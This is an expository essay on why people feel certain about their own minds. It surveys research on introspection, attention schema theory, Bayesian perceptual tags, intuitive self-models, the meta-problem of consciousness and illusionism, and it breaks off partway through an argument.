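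Kozuch and Nichols (2011), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, ran five experiments to find out what people do believe.

| What people judged | Average answers |
|---|---|
| Could someone who is paying close attention fail to know *that* they are having a thought, feeling, urge or decision, or *why*? (1–7, higher means more possible) | That: 4.1. Why: 5.3 |
| Can I usually see what leads me to a decision, or to an urge? (1–7) | Decision: 5.5. Urge: 4.7 |
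| Would people in two older experiments have known what influenced them? (1–7) | Fake pill: 5.2. Word pair: 3.2 |
| Did players in a money game know that they gave more because of a webcam, or because of a drawing of an eye? (1–6) | Webcam: 3.9. Drawing: 2.7 |
| Would I know that I was about to move before my brain's movement area became active? | Flexing a wrist at will: 68% yes. Recoiling from a spider: 19% yes |

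The word pair "ocean–moon" was the cue for Tide. In the pill study, volunteers took electric shocks after swallowing a fake pill that they were told would cause palpitations and butterflies in the stomach. They tolerated four times as much shock as others did, apparently because they blamed the pill for their symptoms, but only 3 of the 12 interviewed said they had done so. Kozuch and Nichols's participants expected the volunteers to have known that they blamed the pill.

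Ordinary people therefore think they know what influences their decisions, especially when the influence looks like a reason, but they don't think they know everything that happens in their minds. They are partly right about decisions, since people choosing homes could say fairly well what they had weighed. But the pill shows that an influence can look like a reason and still go unnoticed by the person it affects. The study is limited because about three quarters of the participants were students at one American university and several averages lie close to the middle of the scale. Kozuch and Nichols also had to exclude half of the participants in the third experiment, who had misunderstood the study they were judging.

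One explanation of why people feel they understand their own decisions does not require an inborn theory. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people overrate their understanding of zips and flush toilets, and lower their ratings once they have to explain how the thing works. They do not overrate their knowledge of film plots or of how to bake cookies. A toilet's visible parts make people think they understand it better than they do, and the thoughts and intentions they notice before a decision have a similar effect. Nobody knows what a complete explanation of a decision would look like, so people don't notice how much theirs leaves out.

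#### Finding no bias inside

*The Introspection Illusion* (Pronin, 2009) shows how people can mistake a failure to find bias in themselves for evidence that they are fair. They look inward for a motive to be unfair and find none, because introspection doesn't reveal most biases. They judge everyone else by behaviour, so they see bias more readily in others than in themselves, a pattern Pronin calls the bias blind spot.

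In one of her studies, students took a supposed test of social intelligence and were all told they had done badly. They thought aloud about whether the test was any good, rated it, and said whether their low score might have biased the rating. Observers also judged how biased each student was. The more harshly a student rated the test, the more biased observers thought the student was (a correlation of 0.48), but students' judgements of their own bias barely correlated with how harshly they rated it (0.17). Some observers also heard the students' thoughts, but this didn't change their judgements, which was reasonable because only 3 of the 27 students voiced any suspicion of bias. With so few students, the difference between the correlations could be due to chance, but a second study of a different bias produced the same pattern.

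Another experiment tested more directly whether people search their feelings for signs of bias. Students at an elite American university read about a plan, printed on purple paper, to penalise applicants from the Northeast. The plan annoyed students from the Northeast, who rated themselves as somewhat biased. Others from the Northeast who had first heard that purple paper irritated people rated themselves as less biased, presumably because they blamed their annoyance on the paper.

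This kind of certainty is fairly easy to weaken. Students who read a short article about unconscious influences and the limits of introspection no longer rated themselves as less biased than their classmates. They may only have learned to give a more modest answer, since the study did not test whether they became better at noticing a bias as it occurred. Still, a short article changed their answers, and it would take much more to persuade most people that the felt character of experience is an illusion. A folk theory of access is therefore unlikely to explain that resistance by itself.

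### Nobody to correct the mistake

Caporuscio's account suggests why people may feel certain of judgements about their own minds that could be false. She separates judgements like "I am feeling this", which cannot be false but are uninformative, from informative ones like "I have a throbbing pain on the right side of my head". The second kind depends on what the person believes about pain, throbbing, left and right. "I am feeling something negative" lies in between. Each added detail makes the judgement more useful but also adds a way for it to be false. Someone who doesn't notice the difference may feel as sure of "I am anxious" as of "I feel this".

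She argues that people form informative judgements about their minds in the same way as they form beliefs about the weather, and uses a five-stage model by Michael Connors and Peter Halligan to show how. Something triggers the process, such as a dark cloud. The person thinks of possible explanations, compares them, accepts one, and then perceives and remembers things in light of it. In introspection, the trigger is an experience. For example, a man feels an unpleasant sensation and wonders whether it is hunger or anxiety. He has just eaten and has a deadline tomorrow, so he concludes that he is anxious, but he has a parasite and is actually hungry. His reasoning is good, but one of his background beliefs is false. People can also lack the right concept, as when someone who has never heard of intrusive thoughts mistakes them for desires. Or they may prefer a more flattering answer, as when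 a woman who is angry with a friend for petty reasons decides that she isn't angry.

All this can happen too quickly to notice, so the conclusion feels like a direct observation. Caporuscio says that her argument does not depend on this model, which matters because no theory of how people form beliefs is widely accepted.

If a man mistakes smoke for a rain cloud, a neighbour may correct him, and no rain will fall, but nobody can look at his hunger to check whether he is right about it. Kozuch and Nichols similarly argue that hardly anything ever refutes a person's explanation of their own decision. They contrast this with memory, since everyone has struggled to recall a name. People start out confident in beliefs about their own minds without checking them, and they stay confident because nothing contradicts them.

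Checking a belief about one's own mind can even create misleading support for it. To find out whether he is anxious, the man might think about his deadline, and the thought may make him anxious. Some philosophers say that people have authority over their minds because they partly shape them, so that deciding "I'm calm" can be calming. Caporuscio accepts that this happens but replies that it is control rather than knowledge, and that it often fails. If people could always feel whatever they judged themselves to feel, they would have nothing to discover by looking inward.

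The evidence that these beliefs feel certain because they are rarely challenged is indirect. People who had missed the loss of colour at the edge of a virtual street believed it at once when the experimenters pointed it out, which suggests that they had kept their earlier belief mainly because nothing had challenged it. But other people can sometimes correct a belief that can't be checked directly, and the correction may be rejected. When Schwitzgebel's wife tells him that he is angry, he denies it at the time. A better test would give one group regular feedback on introspective answers that experimenters can check, such as how much each feature of a home mattered to them, and see whether that group also became less sure about answers that nobody can check.

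#### Can someone be deluded about their own experience?

The standard American manual of mental disorders defines a delusion as a false belief about *external* reality that a person keeps despite obvious proof to the contrary. One reason for this restriction is the old idea that nobody could be so badly wrong about their own mind. If informative introspective beliefs fail in the same ways as other beliefs, that reason no longer holds. Caporuscio argues that "introspective delusions" are possible.

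Her model for introspective delusions is Capgras delusion, in which a patient believes impostors have replaced family and friends. On the two-fault theory, the patient recognises a face but no longer has the usual emotional response to it, which suggests the idea of an impostor, and a second fault keeps the patient from rejecting that idea. Anton's syndrome would be the introspective equivalent, with imagery rather than a missing emotion prompting the false belief. On this view, doctors should not automatically take a patient's word for what the patient is experiencing. The argument removes an objection to the idea of introspective delusions but does not establish that anyone has one. That depends on what patients with Anton's syndrome experience.

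### Healthy people and patients

A folk theory of introspection cannot explain why people deny paralysis. Most patients who cannot move an arm after a stroke know it, and they presumably had the same theory before their strokes as the patients who deny it. A lack of correction cannot explain the denial either, since doctors and relatives keep correcting these patients, and a woman with Anton's syndrome gets evidence of her blindness every time she walks into a table. The most plausible explanation is that these patients fail to weigh the evidence against their beliefs. Healthy people do this to a mild degree when they protect a flattering belief, but they usually give it up when the evidence is in front of them.

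In healthy people, this certainty probably comes mostly from the folk theory and the lack of correction, which reinforce each other. People who expect to know their own reasons have little cause to look for a way to check them, and without such a check they keep expecting to know them.

In everyone, most of the brain's representations come without a signal that marks them as representations. Patients have also lost signals that other people rely on, such as the one that indicates an arm has not moved.

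The controlled evidence on insight comes from healthy people, in whom an anagram moves a belief by less than one point on a twelve-point scale. More striking accounts come from patients. Laukkonen and colleagues cite the philosopher Rob Sips, who described an accelerating stream of "aha" moments that wrecked his view of the world during a psychosis. They also cite the mathematician John Nash, who said he took his ideas about supernatural beings seriously because they had come to him in the same way as his mathematical ones. Nobody has yet tested whether the process at work in the anagram studies, running much faster or stronger, can produce a delusion.

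## The brain's simplified models of its own activity

A folk theory of introspection and a lack of correction may explain why people are so sure about their own minds, but not why they describe their minds as they do. People say that awareness is something inside them that takes hold of things, and that red is a simple quality with no parts. They don't notice nerve cells when they introspect. Several researchers think these descriptions come from self-models, which are simplified representations of the brain's own processes that it builds because it needs them to control or predict its activity.

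### Why a controller simplifies

When someone reaches for a mug, signals from the arm take time to arrive. Suppose that they take a tenth of a second and that the hand is moving at one metre per second. The hand is then always 10 centimetres ahead of the latest news about it, and a brain that steered by the news alone would overshoot. It can do better by estimating:

current position ≈ last signalled position + speed × delay

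This estimate leaves out muscle fibres, blood vessels and bones. Including them would take time and energy and would hardly improve the reach.

In *Illusionism Big and Small*, Graziano (2024) imagines a man, Bob, who shuts his eyes and describes his right arm by feel. Bob reports an appendage about a metre long, with a joint in the middle and little sticks at the end, and says it is now raised. He is usually right about its position, but he can't describe its muscles. If he lost the arm, he might still feel it. His description comes from the body schema, the brain's constantly updated model of the body, which neurologists have studied for more than a century.

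A simplified model can leave out detail without being false. Bob said nothing false about his muscles, because he didn't mention them. A simplified model leads to a false belief when it replaces the missing detail with something simpler that isn't there, or when a person assumes that the model is complete. Colour is an example of such a replacement. An apple reflects a complicated mixture of wavelengths, which the visual system compresses into a single colour. This helps people find apples, but it is wrong to conclude that the skin has one simple property, redness.

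### From attention to a claim of awareness

In attention schema theory, which Graziano and Sabine Kastner proposed in 2011, the brain builds a simplified model of its own attention, much as it does of the arm. Suppose someone is looking at a red mug while a radio plays and a knee aches. The groups of nerve cells that carry information about the mug, the radio and the knee compete, and each tends to suppress the others. If the mug's signal prevails, it grows stronger and has more effect on memory, speech and movement. Neuroscientists call this selective strengthening attention.

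To control attention, the brain has to track where attention is directed and predict what will happen if it moves. Graziano thinks the brain therefore builds a rough model of attention, the attention schema. The model leaves out how nerve cells suppress one another, because that information would not help anyone keep their attention on a mug. It represents, roughly, that there is a mug, that there is a self, and that the self has a vivid mental grasp of the mug and can act on it. When this information reaches the systems for thought and speech, the person says "I am aware of the mug". If asked what this awareness is, they describe an inner presence with no mechanism, because the model contains nothing more detailed. They cannot choose to think otherwise, just as they cannot choose to see an apple as some other fruit.

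Graziano argues that having something is not enough to make it reportable, so the simpler explanation, that people report awareness because they have it, is incomplete. The brain has an intricate pattern of blood flow, for example, but nobody can introspect it, because as far as anyone knows the brain does not turn that pattern into information that reaches speech. People can talk about experience only if the brain has encoded information about it, and their descriptions will reflect that information, including any mistakes in it.

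Someone who thinks phenomenal consciousness exists can accept this argument, but they then have to explain how nerve cells encode a felt quality. The argument shows that people's descriptions of awareness could be wrong in ways they cannot detect. How wrong those descriptions are depends on what the brain's model represents.

Graziano looks for something that can affect nerve cells, that roughly resembles awareness as people describe it, and that changes when their reports of awareness change. Anyone would use the same criteria to say that Bob is describing his arm and not his leg. Attention meets all three criteria. Graziano considers other candidates, including the degree to which the brain integrates information, but it is unclear why the brain would need to monitor that. In *Toward a standard model of consciousness*, Graziano, Guterstam and colleagues (2019) try to reconcile the theory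 with some of its rivals, including global workspace theory. Graziano now thinks that a model of the workspace is nearly the same thing as a model of attention, since attention determines what the brain broadcasts.

The match between attention and reported awareness is less exact than he suggests. He says that a driver who was not conscious of a road sign almost certainly paid it no attention. The evidence for this comes largely from people who deny having noticed things, but some people who deny noticing a line can still say where it was. Anyone who believes that attention produces or strengthens experience would also expect the two to occur together, so cases in which one occurs without the other are more informative.

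#### Caricature or illusion

Graziano accepts that his theory is a form of illusionism but prefers to call awareness a "caricature", because most people take calling consciousness an illusion to mean that nothing is there. He compares the self-model to a photograph of a house that someone has photocopied until it is a black-and-white smudge. Anyone who took the smudge literally would believe the house was flat and three inches tall, but there was a real house in front of the camera. On his theory, attention is likewise real, and the distorted picture of it is useful.

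He also has a tactical reason. Blackmore quotes him as saying in 2019 that calling a theory illusionist is "the kiss of death". She thinks he and his colleagues weakened their position by not using the word from the start. In *We Are Machines That Claim to Be Conscious*, he calls attention schema theory an engineering theory, which explains how a machine comes to claim it is conscious, and says the theory may not fit the illusionist category perfectly.

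The choice of word affects which belief counts as mistaken. If awareness is a caricature of attention, a person who says they are aware of a mug is right that something is going on between them and the mug. They are mistaken when they add that this awareness is an inner essence with no mechanism.

### Gaze as a gentle push

If the brain uses a simplified model of attention, the model might contain things that are physically false. In 2018, Arvid Guterstam, Graziano and colleagues looked for such errors in people's models of other people's attention. Volunteers saw a picture of a paper tube standing on a table, with a face at one side looking at it, and judged how far the tube could tilt before it fell over. On average, they thought the tube could lean slightly further towards the face than away from it, as if the gaze were holding it up. The bias disappeared when the face wore a blindfold.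 The volunteers were unaware of the bias and said they did not believe that anything comes out of the eyes.

In 2020 the group followed this up with brain scans. They trained a program to identify the direction of moving patterns from activity in brain areas that respond to motion, then gave it scans of people looking at still pictures of a face gazing at an object. The program identified the direction of the gaze better than chance, but not when the face was blindfolded. The brain seems to represent gaze partly as something that flows from the eyes to the object. That would be a convenient way to keep track of who is looking at what, even though no such flow physically exists.

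These results are the clearest evidence that people model attention in a way that is both useful and wrong, but they concern other people's attention. Graziano thinks the same mechanisms also model one's own attention. This is plausible, but nobody describes their own awareness of an object as a force that might knock it over. The experiments show that such a model can contain false content, but not that the belief in an inner essence arose in this way.

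### Attention without awareness

The theory makes a more specific prediction about a person's own mind. If awareness depends on the model and not on attention itself, attention should still work without awareness, but the brain should control it less well. Similarly, people can still move an arm they cannot feel, but they move it clumsily.

Taylor Webb, Hope Kean and Graziano tested this in 2016. They flashed a cue on a screen, sometimes with a second image that made people unaware of the cue, and measured how strongly the cue drew attention by how quickly people responded to a nearby target. The cue drew attention whether or not people were aware of it. But when they were unaware of it, their attention was less stable over time and depended more on how much the cue stood out from its background, and the suppression that usually keeps attention from returning to an irrelevant place was weaker.

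The theory predicts this result, but a weaker signal from the cue could also explain it. The second image that removed awareness also interfered with the brain's processing of the cue. That interference could have caused both the lack of awareness and the poorer control, without any model of attention.

Scans by the same laboratory have linked awareness to activity at the temporoparietal junction, a region above and behind the ear. Graziano therefore places the attention schema there, though he says its location does not matter to his argument. The region is also active when people think about what others believe and when something unexpected catches their attention, so its activity, while compatible with the theory, is weak evidence that it contains a model of one's own attention.

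### Agents with and without a schema

Researchers can remove a model from an artificial agent much more cleanly than from a person. In 2021 Andrew Wilterson and Graziano trained an agent to catch a falling ball on a screen full of visual noise. The agent could move a small window of attention that cleared the noise from the area it covered. It learned to catch the ball well when it had a running record of the window's position, and badly when it did not.

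Wilterson and Graziano had built that record into the agent, so the experiment could not show whether a learning system would develop one by itself. Piefke and Doerig (2024), in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, gave a similar agent spare capacity with no assigned use. The agent used it to track its own attention, which helped most when the location of its attention window was most uncertain. This supports the idea that self-models exist for control, but also limits it, because an agent that can easily determine where its attention is has little need for a self-model.

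Other experiments test whether a model of its own attention, or attention schema, helps an agent interact with other agents. In *Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (Liu, Bolotta and colleagues, 2023), agents that had to coordinate did best when they used the schema as part of an internal control loop, though Liu and colleagues call their results preliminary. *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports a more controlled comparison. One agent had to judge the state of another agent's attention, and the experimenters trained each of the two either with or without the ability to predict its own attention. Agents with this ability learned to judge another agent's attention better, and their own attention was easier for other agents to learn to judge.

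None of these agents produces any statements about awareness. Their models are useful because they track roughly where attention is. The experiments therefore support the theory's first claim, that a model of attention is useful, but don't test its second, that a system using such a model would describe an inner essence. A direct test would need an agent that could describe its own states but had learned nothing from human talk about consciousness, since otherwise it might just repeat what people say.

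### A signal that an agent cannot doubt

Attention schema theory is about awareness in general. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz wants to explain why people believe in particular felt qualities, such as the redness of the mug, and he starts from how any agent should learn from its senses. Schwarz (2018), in *Imaginary Foundations*, begins with the standard Bayesian rule for learning some evidence E:

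new probability of A = old probability of A given E

After this update, E has a probability of 1, so E has to be something the agent can be certain of. Suppose the agent looks at a wall that appears red. It should not become certain that the wall is red, because a white wall under red light would look the same. It should not even become certain that there is a wall, because it might be looking at a picture on a screen. No ordinary statement about the world seems certain enough to be E.

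The philosopher Richard Jeffrey tried to do without certainty. In his account, an experience raises the probability of "the wall is red" to, say, 0.82, and the agent adjusts its other beliefs to fit. But Jeffrey never explained where the 0.82 comes from. The same glance should lead to a lower figure if the agent painted the wall white yesterday. Rudolf Carnap raised this problem in letters to Jeffrey in 1957, and Schwarz thinks nobody has solved it.

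His own solution is to imagine designing a robot. Whenever its camera produces a certain signal, the robot becomes certain of an invented proposition, which we can call T. T is just a tag. It doesn't describe the wall or the electrical activity in the camera. The robot also has expectations about when T will turn up. Suppose that it thinks the wall is equally likely to be red or white, and expects T with a probability of 0.9 if the wall is red and 0.2 if it is white. When the signal arrives:

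probability of red = (0.9 × 0.5) ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.45 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 0.82

If the robot had earlier evidence that the wall was white, and gave red a probability of only 0.1, the same signal would raise that probability to about 0.33. Jeffrey's version lacked this flexibility.

Tags also prevent the robot from counting the same evidence twice. If it looks again from the same place in the same light, it should expect to get T again whatever colour the wall is, so the second look should barely change its probability that the wall is red. If it treated the second look as fresh evidence, that probability would rise to 0.95, and more looks could make it nearly certain.

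#### Why the tag resists analysis

A robot could in principle use accurate descriptions of its electrical signals instead of tags. But a robot that hunts for mushrooms does not need information about electrochemistry, and tags require far fewer resources. If an engineer replaced the camera with one that produced different signals, only the link between signals and tags would have to change.

Schwarz (2019), in *From Sensor Variables to Phenomenal Facts*, argues that evolution probably arrived at a similar solution. An eye with a million receptors, each able to distinguish ten kinds of light, has so many possible states (a one followed by a million zeros) that a brain could not store what each implies about the world. The brain first has to compress the receptors' signals into colours, edges and shapes, and Schwarz suggests that the tags belong to this compressed output. This version is more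 plausible than one that tags every raw signal, because consciousness does not simply follow the activity of the sense organs. Schwarz admits, however, that the link to consciousness is speculative.

Suppose that such an agent learns to talk and starts to think about its own perception. It is certain of T whenever the signal arrives, but it is never quite certain of anything about the wall. If it does not know whether its nerve cells are releasing a particular chemical, it still will not know after learning T. It cannot break T down into anything simpler, because T only has to differ from the other tags. And however much physics it learns, it can always imagine that physics being true and T being false. It may well conclude that perception reveals an extra kind of fact that physics leaves out, even if it lives in a completely physical world.

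Schwarz applies this to Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has never seen a colour. When she finally sees something red, she seems to learn something new. On Schwarz's account, she becomes certain of a tag that she could not have worked out from the physical facts, and explaining this does not require any non-physical fact.

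His account also covers an intuition that philosophers discuss less often. It seems possible that looking at a red flower could have felt like burning one's fingers, yet a world like that seems bizarre. It seems possible because no tag follows logically from any fact about the world, and bizarre because perception would be useless unless agents began with strong expectations about what usually causes each tag. The account explains both reactions with the same mechanism, which counts in its favour.

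Schwarz thinks that someone who has burnt their fingers and says "that hurts" is using the words correctly and is not mistaken. At most, he says, such reports are, in a strict philosophical sense, neither true nor false, because the tag does not represent the world as being any particular way. The false belief is the further one that the pain has a nonphysical property.

### Qualities as inferred causes

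Schwarz's tags are where perceptual inference starts, whereas Clark, Friston and Wilkinson (2019), in *Bayesing Qualia*, think felt qualities are among its conclusions. On their view, the brain explains its sensory input by guessing at hidden causes. Some guesses are about whole objects, such as mugs and dogs, and others are about qualities such as redness, at a middle level between raw input and whole objects. The brain makes both kinds of guess in the same way, but it is especially certain of the middle-level ones, and agents clever enough to think about them come to see them as "irreducibly special".

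Unlike Schwarz, they think the brain is never quite 100% certain, because a guess with a probability of 1 could not change in response to new evidence, and that would block later processing. The person, however, experiences this near-certainty as complete certainty.

Kammerer, in *Certainty and our sense of acquaintance with experiences*, credits both accounts with an important advantage, which is that they can explain why people still believe in special inner qualities after careful thought. If the belief came only from faulty reasoning, careful thought should correct it, but a belief that results from the way perception works would persist. He nevertheless rejects both accounts for two reasons.

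First, he doubts that people are completely certain about their experience. The blindfolded student who mistakes an icicle for a blade soon admits that he felt cold, not pain. Many people can be talked out of the belief that they see sharp colour everywhere, and some philosophers deny that they have phenomenal experiences at all. If people are only nearly certain, their certainty isn't unique to experience, since they are also nearly certain that they have two hands. Saying that the brain is nearly certain and the person fully certain doesn't help, because the person has the doubts.

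Schwarz has a partial answer. The tags are much finer than words such as "pain" and "cold", so a person could be certain of a tag and still classify it wrongly, which is how Chalmers explained similar cases. But this preserves certainty only about something people may be unable to report, so Kammerer can fairly ask how that certainty explains what they say.

Kammerer also objects that certainty would not explain why experience seems to be directly present and to reveal its full nature. People are certain that 1 + 1 = 2, but numbers do not seem present to them as a toothache does. He adds that being confident in a judgement is different from having a belief about how one came to know it. This second point is a good one, and neither account fully addresses it. The arithmetic example is weaker against Schwarz, whose tags have other features besides certainty. Unlike sums, they come and go with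 the state of the senses, and the agent could not have predicted from anything else it knows which one was coming. Kammerer acknowledges that he may be criticising a version of the view that relies on certainty alone.

### An inner agent that wants and decides

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, reviewed Graziano's *Rethinking Consciousness* in 2020 and liked how concrete and computational the theory was. He has since developed his own account in *Intuitive Self-Models*, a series of eight posts that he began publishing in 2024. His account starts from prediction, whereas Graziano's starts from control.

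Byrnes assumes that the brain constantly predicts what will happen next and revises its models when a prediction is wrong. A baby who often sees cars forms the concept of a car, and then learns to expect cars on streets. If she only watched the world, she would need no model of herself, because only things outside her would bring cars to mind. But people also think of cars because they want to go for a drive or are worried about the brakes. To predict when the thought of a car will come up, the brain has to model its own activity.

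The cortex, the brain's outer layer, can hold roughly one thought at a time. Someone who is thinking about a pencil is more likely to mention it, look at it or pick it up. The brain therefore learns to represent things as being "in awareness", a space that only one thought can occupy. Byrnes considers this representation fairly accurate, as far as it goes.

Byrnes thinks the ordinary idea of the will is much less accurate. A rock becomes predictable after a little handling. The static on a television screen is unpredictable, but nobody needs to predict it. A live mouse is unpredictable in ways that matter, and remains so however long one watches it. Byrnes suggests that the brain comes to treat this unpredictability as a property of the mouse, much as people treat a joke as funny in itself. The brain also learns that some unpredictable things have predictable results. Nobody can foresee exactly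 how a man will move his hand towards his coffee, but he will probably end up drinking it. Byrnes thinks this pattern is the basis of the idea of wanting.

People find the same pattern in themselves. An attractive idea comes to mind and sets off planning. The plans are a surprise, and the idea often comes true. The brain explains this the way it explains the mouse's behavior, by positing something inside that wants and decides. Byrnes calls this inner agent the Active Self and argues that nothing in the brain corresponds to it.

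If Byrnes is right, we would expect people to feel, mistakenly, that a decision cannot have a mechanism behind it, because their model treats unpredictability as part of what the will is. When a clock with hidden gears surprises them, they attribute the surprise to not understanding the gears. Byrnes argues in *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions*, the last post in the series (revised July 2026), that intuitions about free will have very little to do with how desires, urges and self-control work.

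Since the brain learns its self-model, it could also learn a different one. Byrnes compares this to a silhouette of a dancer that some people see spinning clockwise and others anticlockwise. Similarly, he says, one person might take inner speech for their own thinking and another might hear it as someone else's voice. He extends the idea to trance and to meditators who report that their sense of an inner agent has disappeared. Graziano, on the other hand, argues that because nearly everyone has much the same model of awareness, it probably represents something. Both could be right if people represent awareness in much the same way but differ a good deal in how they represent the will.

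Byrnes's account is mostly an argument from how a predictive system ought to learn. He has not tested it experimentally, and the unusual states he discusses were known before he proposed it. The account would be more convincing if it predicted something new, for example that children who are slower to treat animals and people as having aims are also slower to describe themselves as deciding things.

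### Prediction or redescription

After the fact, anyone can describe any mistake about the mind as the result of a simplified model. To predict mistakes, a theory has to specify in advance what the model will leave out. If the model exists for control, people should be good at describing what they need to steer themselves and bad at describing the rest. The people who chose between homes and films seem to fit this rule, since they knew which features they had cared about but were often wrong about how they had combined them. But combining features properly also matters for making good choices, so the same rule could have explained accurate descriptions of how they did it.

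An experimenter could avoid this problem by changing what control requires. One group might practise a task that they can do well only by allowing for the time their attention takes to move from one place to another. Another group would practise a similar task in which this delay makes no difference. If self-models serve control, the first group should get better at reporting the delay, but no better at reporting aspects of attention that the task did not require. If both groups got better at reporting the delay, or neither did, that would count against the idea.

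An attention schema could explain why people think they have an inner awareness that belongs to a self and has no moving parts. Even if well supported, it would not explain why red and pain seem to have such different qualities, or why each seems impossible to describe to someone who has never experienced it. A person can attend to a red mug and then to an aching knee, and a model of attention would represent the two acts in much the same way. Graziano can say that the visual system provides the information about the colour and the attention schema adds the idea of experiencing it. But then the apparent simplicity of red comes from the compression of wavelengths into colours and has little to do with attention.

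Schwarz's account deals with this better, because each quality has its own tag. But it has the opposite difficulty of explaining why people do not find a special quality in every sensory signal that affects their beliefs. In blindsight, for example, visual information improves people's guesses, yet they report no visual quality. Schwarz could answer that this information affects the guesses without passing through the general model of the world that uses tags.

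Researchers could test that answer. The robot combined its signal with what it already believed about the wall, so the same signal gave 0.82 in one case and 0.33 in the other. Suppose an experimenter tells a patient with blindsight that the hidden shape will be a circle nine times out of ten. If the visual information bypasses the general model, the patient should be worse at combining this advice with information from the blind part of their visual field than with information from the part where they can see.

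## The belief that experience has ineffable inner qualities

Self-models may explain how a brain comes to describe its own experience as special, but the description could still be true. After thinking about how a red mug looks, many people will say that the redness is private, because nobody can check whether the mug looks the same to someone else. They may also call it ineffable, meaning that no words could convey it to someone blind from birth, and simple, meaning that it has no parts. It also seems nonphysical, because a complete description of the brain would apparently leave it out.

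Philosophers draw out these convictions with thought experiments. In one, a person's red and green experiences have been swapped since birth. In another, an exact physical copy of a person, called a "zombie", walks and talks like the original but has no experience. Anyone who finds these cases possible seems to think of the quality of an experience as something in addition to the brain and behaviour.

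### Explaining what people say

The "hard problem" is Chalmers's name for the question of why physical processes give rise to experience at all. He contrasts it with "easy" problems, such as explaining memory or speech, which scientists can solve by finding the mechanism responsible. Chalmers (2018) points out in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness* that the remark "I can't see how experience could be physical" is also speech. Explaining why people make such remarks, and why they believe them, is therefore one of the easy problems, which he calls the meta-problem.

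Chalmers calls these beliefs problem intuitions. The main ones are that consciousness is hard to explain, that it is non-physical or fundamental, that people know their own consciousness in a special way, and that a physical copy of a person might not be conscious.

Chalmers wants an explanation of this belief that doesn't mention consciousness. It may be true that people say redness is ineffable because it is and they notice, but that doesn't help solve the hard problem. He and some others also think that nobody could have a full belief about the felt quality of pain without consciousness, so he narrows the question to why people judge that they have *some* property that they know in a special way and cannot explain physically.

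Even a dualist can look for such an explanation. Suppose a non-physical mind steers the brain by carrying out some computation. A scientist could explain what people say by describing that computation without saying what carries it out, just as a physicalist can describe the computation behind behaviour without mentioning nerve cells.

Realists have a reason to try to explain these intuitions, because whatever produces experience is presumably closely connected to whatever makes people talk about it. Illusionists have a stronger reason, since a complete explanation would leave them with no hard problem to solve. Sękowski and Rorot (2021) think the two camps can agree on the questions and work together at the level of the meta-problem. Papineau, who thinks that experience is both real and physical, also holds in *Response to Chalmers' 'The Meta-Problem of Consciousness'* (2019) that explaining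 these intuitions is the key to the subject.

White (2021) is less hopeful. In *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, he argues that each of the main positions can explain why people say what they do about experience, and that nobody can tell which explanation is right without already assuming one of the positions. This is a fair warning about explanations that merely fit the intuitions, but it has less force against explanations that make different predictions about who should have the intuitions or what should weaken them.

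Many explanations also fail a test that Chalmers proposes, because they apply equally to things that people don't find mysterious. The brain's modelling of its own states is not enough to explain why experience seems mysterious, because people also represent their own beliefs, such as the belief that Canberra is in Australia, and hardly anyone finds those mysterious in the same way. Recognising experiences without being able to say how is not enough either, because people can recognise a kind of cactus that way, and nobody concludes that the cactus is non-physical.

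### What illusionists deny

If someone appeared to move objects by thought alone, scientists could revise physics, look for a known force that explained it, or try to work out how the trick was done. *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (Frankish, 2016) recommends the last approach for phenomenal consciousness.

On Frankish's view, a person who looks at the mug enters a brain state with many complicated physical properties. The state carries information about the colour, calls up associations and prepares reactions. Introspection misses this detail and represents the state as having a single, simple feel that the state does not have. Frankish calls the physical property that typically triggers this mistake a quasi-phenomenal property.

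Nicholas Humphrey uses an analogy to explain how people could mistakenly believe that their experience has ineffable inner qualities. The psychologist Richard Gregory built an ungainly object that, from exactly the right angle, looks like a solid Penrose triangle, which cannot exist in three dimensions. Humphrey suggests that a brain state may similarly look unremarkable to a scientist but seem to have impossible properties to the person introspecting on it.

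Illusionists accept that people detect injuries, hate them and try to make them stop, and Frankish doesn't want to ban everyday talk about feelings. After a performance of *King Lear*, someone might say that Lear's anguish was heartbreaking. The remark is about the fiction, not the actor's gestures, and it makes sense even though nobody on the stage was in anguish. Frankish thinks that talk about how experience feels works in much the same way, except that most people don't realize they are describing a fiction.

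#### Milder views

Many physicalists hold that experience exists but lacks some of the features people attribute to it, such as being private or ineffable. Frankish calls this weak illusionism and defends a strong version himself. Blackmore's position is also milder than his, since she calls only the stream of consciousness and its inner observer delusions, not the sensations.

The philosopher Derk Pereboom is harder to classify. He compares introspection with colour vision, which arguably represents surfaces as having properties that resemble our sensations, though surfaces have no such properties. Introspection may likewise represent experiences as having a qualitative nature that they lack. Kammerer notes in *Can you believe it?* that Pereboom defends this only as an open possibility. Pereboom also uses "phenomenal properties" for whatever introspection picks out, so he can say that they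 exist even if they are nothing like they seem. In that case, Frankish would say that only quasi-phenomenal properties exist.

Frankish thinks the milder views are unstable. He asks what is left of the redness that is still a feel if it is not private, ineffable or intrinsic. If nothing is left, the view is strong illusionism. Chalmers, who thinks phenomenal consciousness is real, agrees that weak illusionism doesn't help with the hard problem, which arises as soon as anyone admits that there is something it is like to see red. A physicalist such as Papineau can answer that the experience itself is left, and that it is a brain process, though people find this hard to believe. That answer is consistent, but it doesn't explain why the process should feel like anything. Frankish prefers to treat the feel as an illusion because he thinks he can explain the illusion but not a real feel.

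His main argument for illusionism is that when something resists physical explanation, or can be detected from only one point of view, the simplest explanation is usually that it isn't there. Resistance to explanation is weak evidence by itself, since physicists discovered superconductivity in 1911 and took more than 40 years to explain it. Being detectable from only one point of view matters more, because any laboratory could check for superconductivity, while each person's felt qualities show up only in that person's introspection. But a realist would expect this of felt qualities if they exist.

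### An unconscious inference

Frankish leaves it to others to explain in detail how the mistake arises. In *Illusionism about Phenomenal Consciousness*, Shabasson (2021) suggests that people unconsciously and wrongly infer that experience has these qualities, for reasons that follow from three assumptions about the mind.

Shabasson assumes that a brain process sorts sensory states into types by their physical signatures. The person gets the result, such as "I'm having a red experience", but cannot observe the process or the signatures. He calls this introspective opacity.

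He also assumes that such results seem infallible. He thinks people feel they cannot be wrong about how things seem to them because they have no way to check and no inclination to try.

Finally, he assumes that people who make a judgement always believe, at least tacitly, that something justifies it. That would explain why it is absurd to say "It's raining, but I have no reason to believe it". Together, these assumptions lead to an inference like this:

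1. I know for certain that I am having a red experience.
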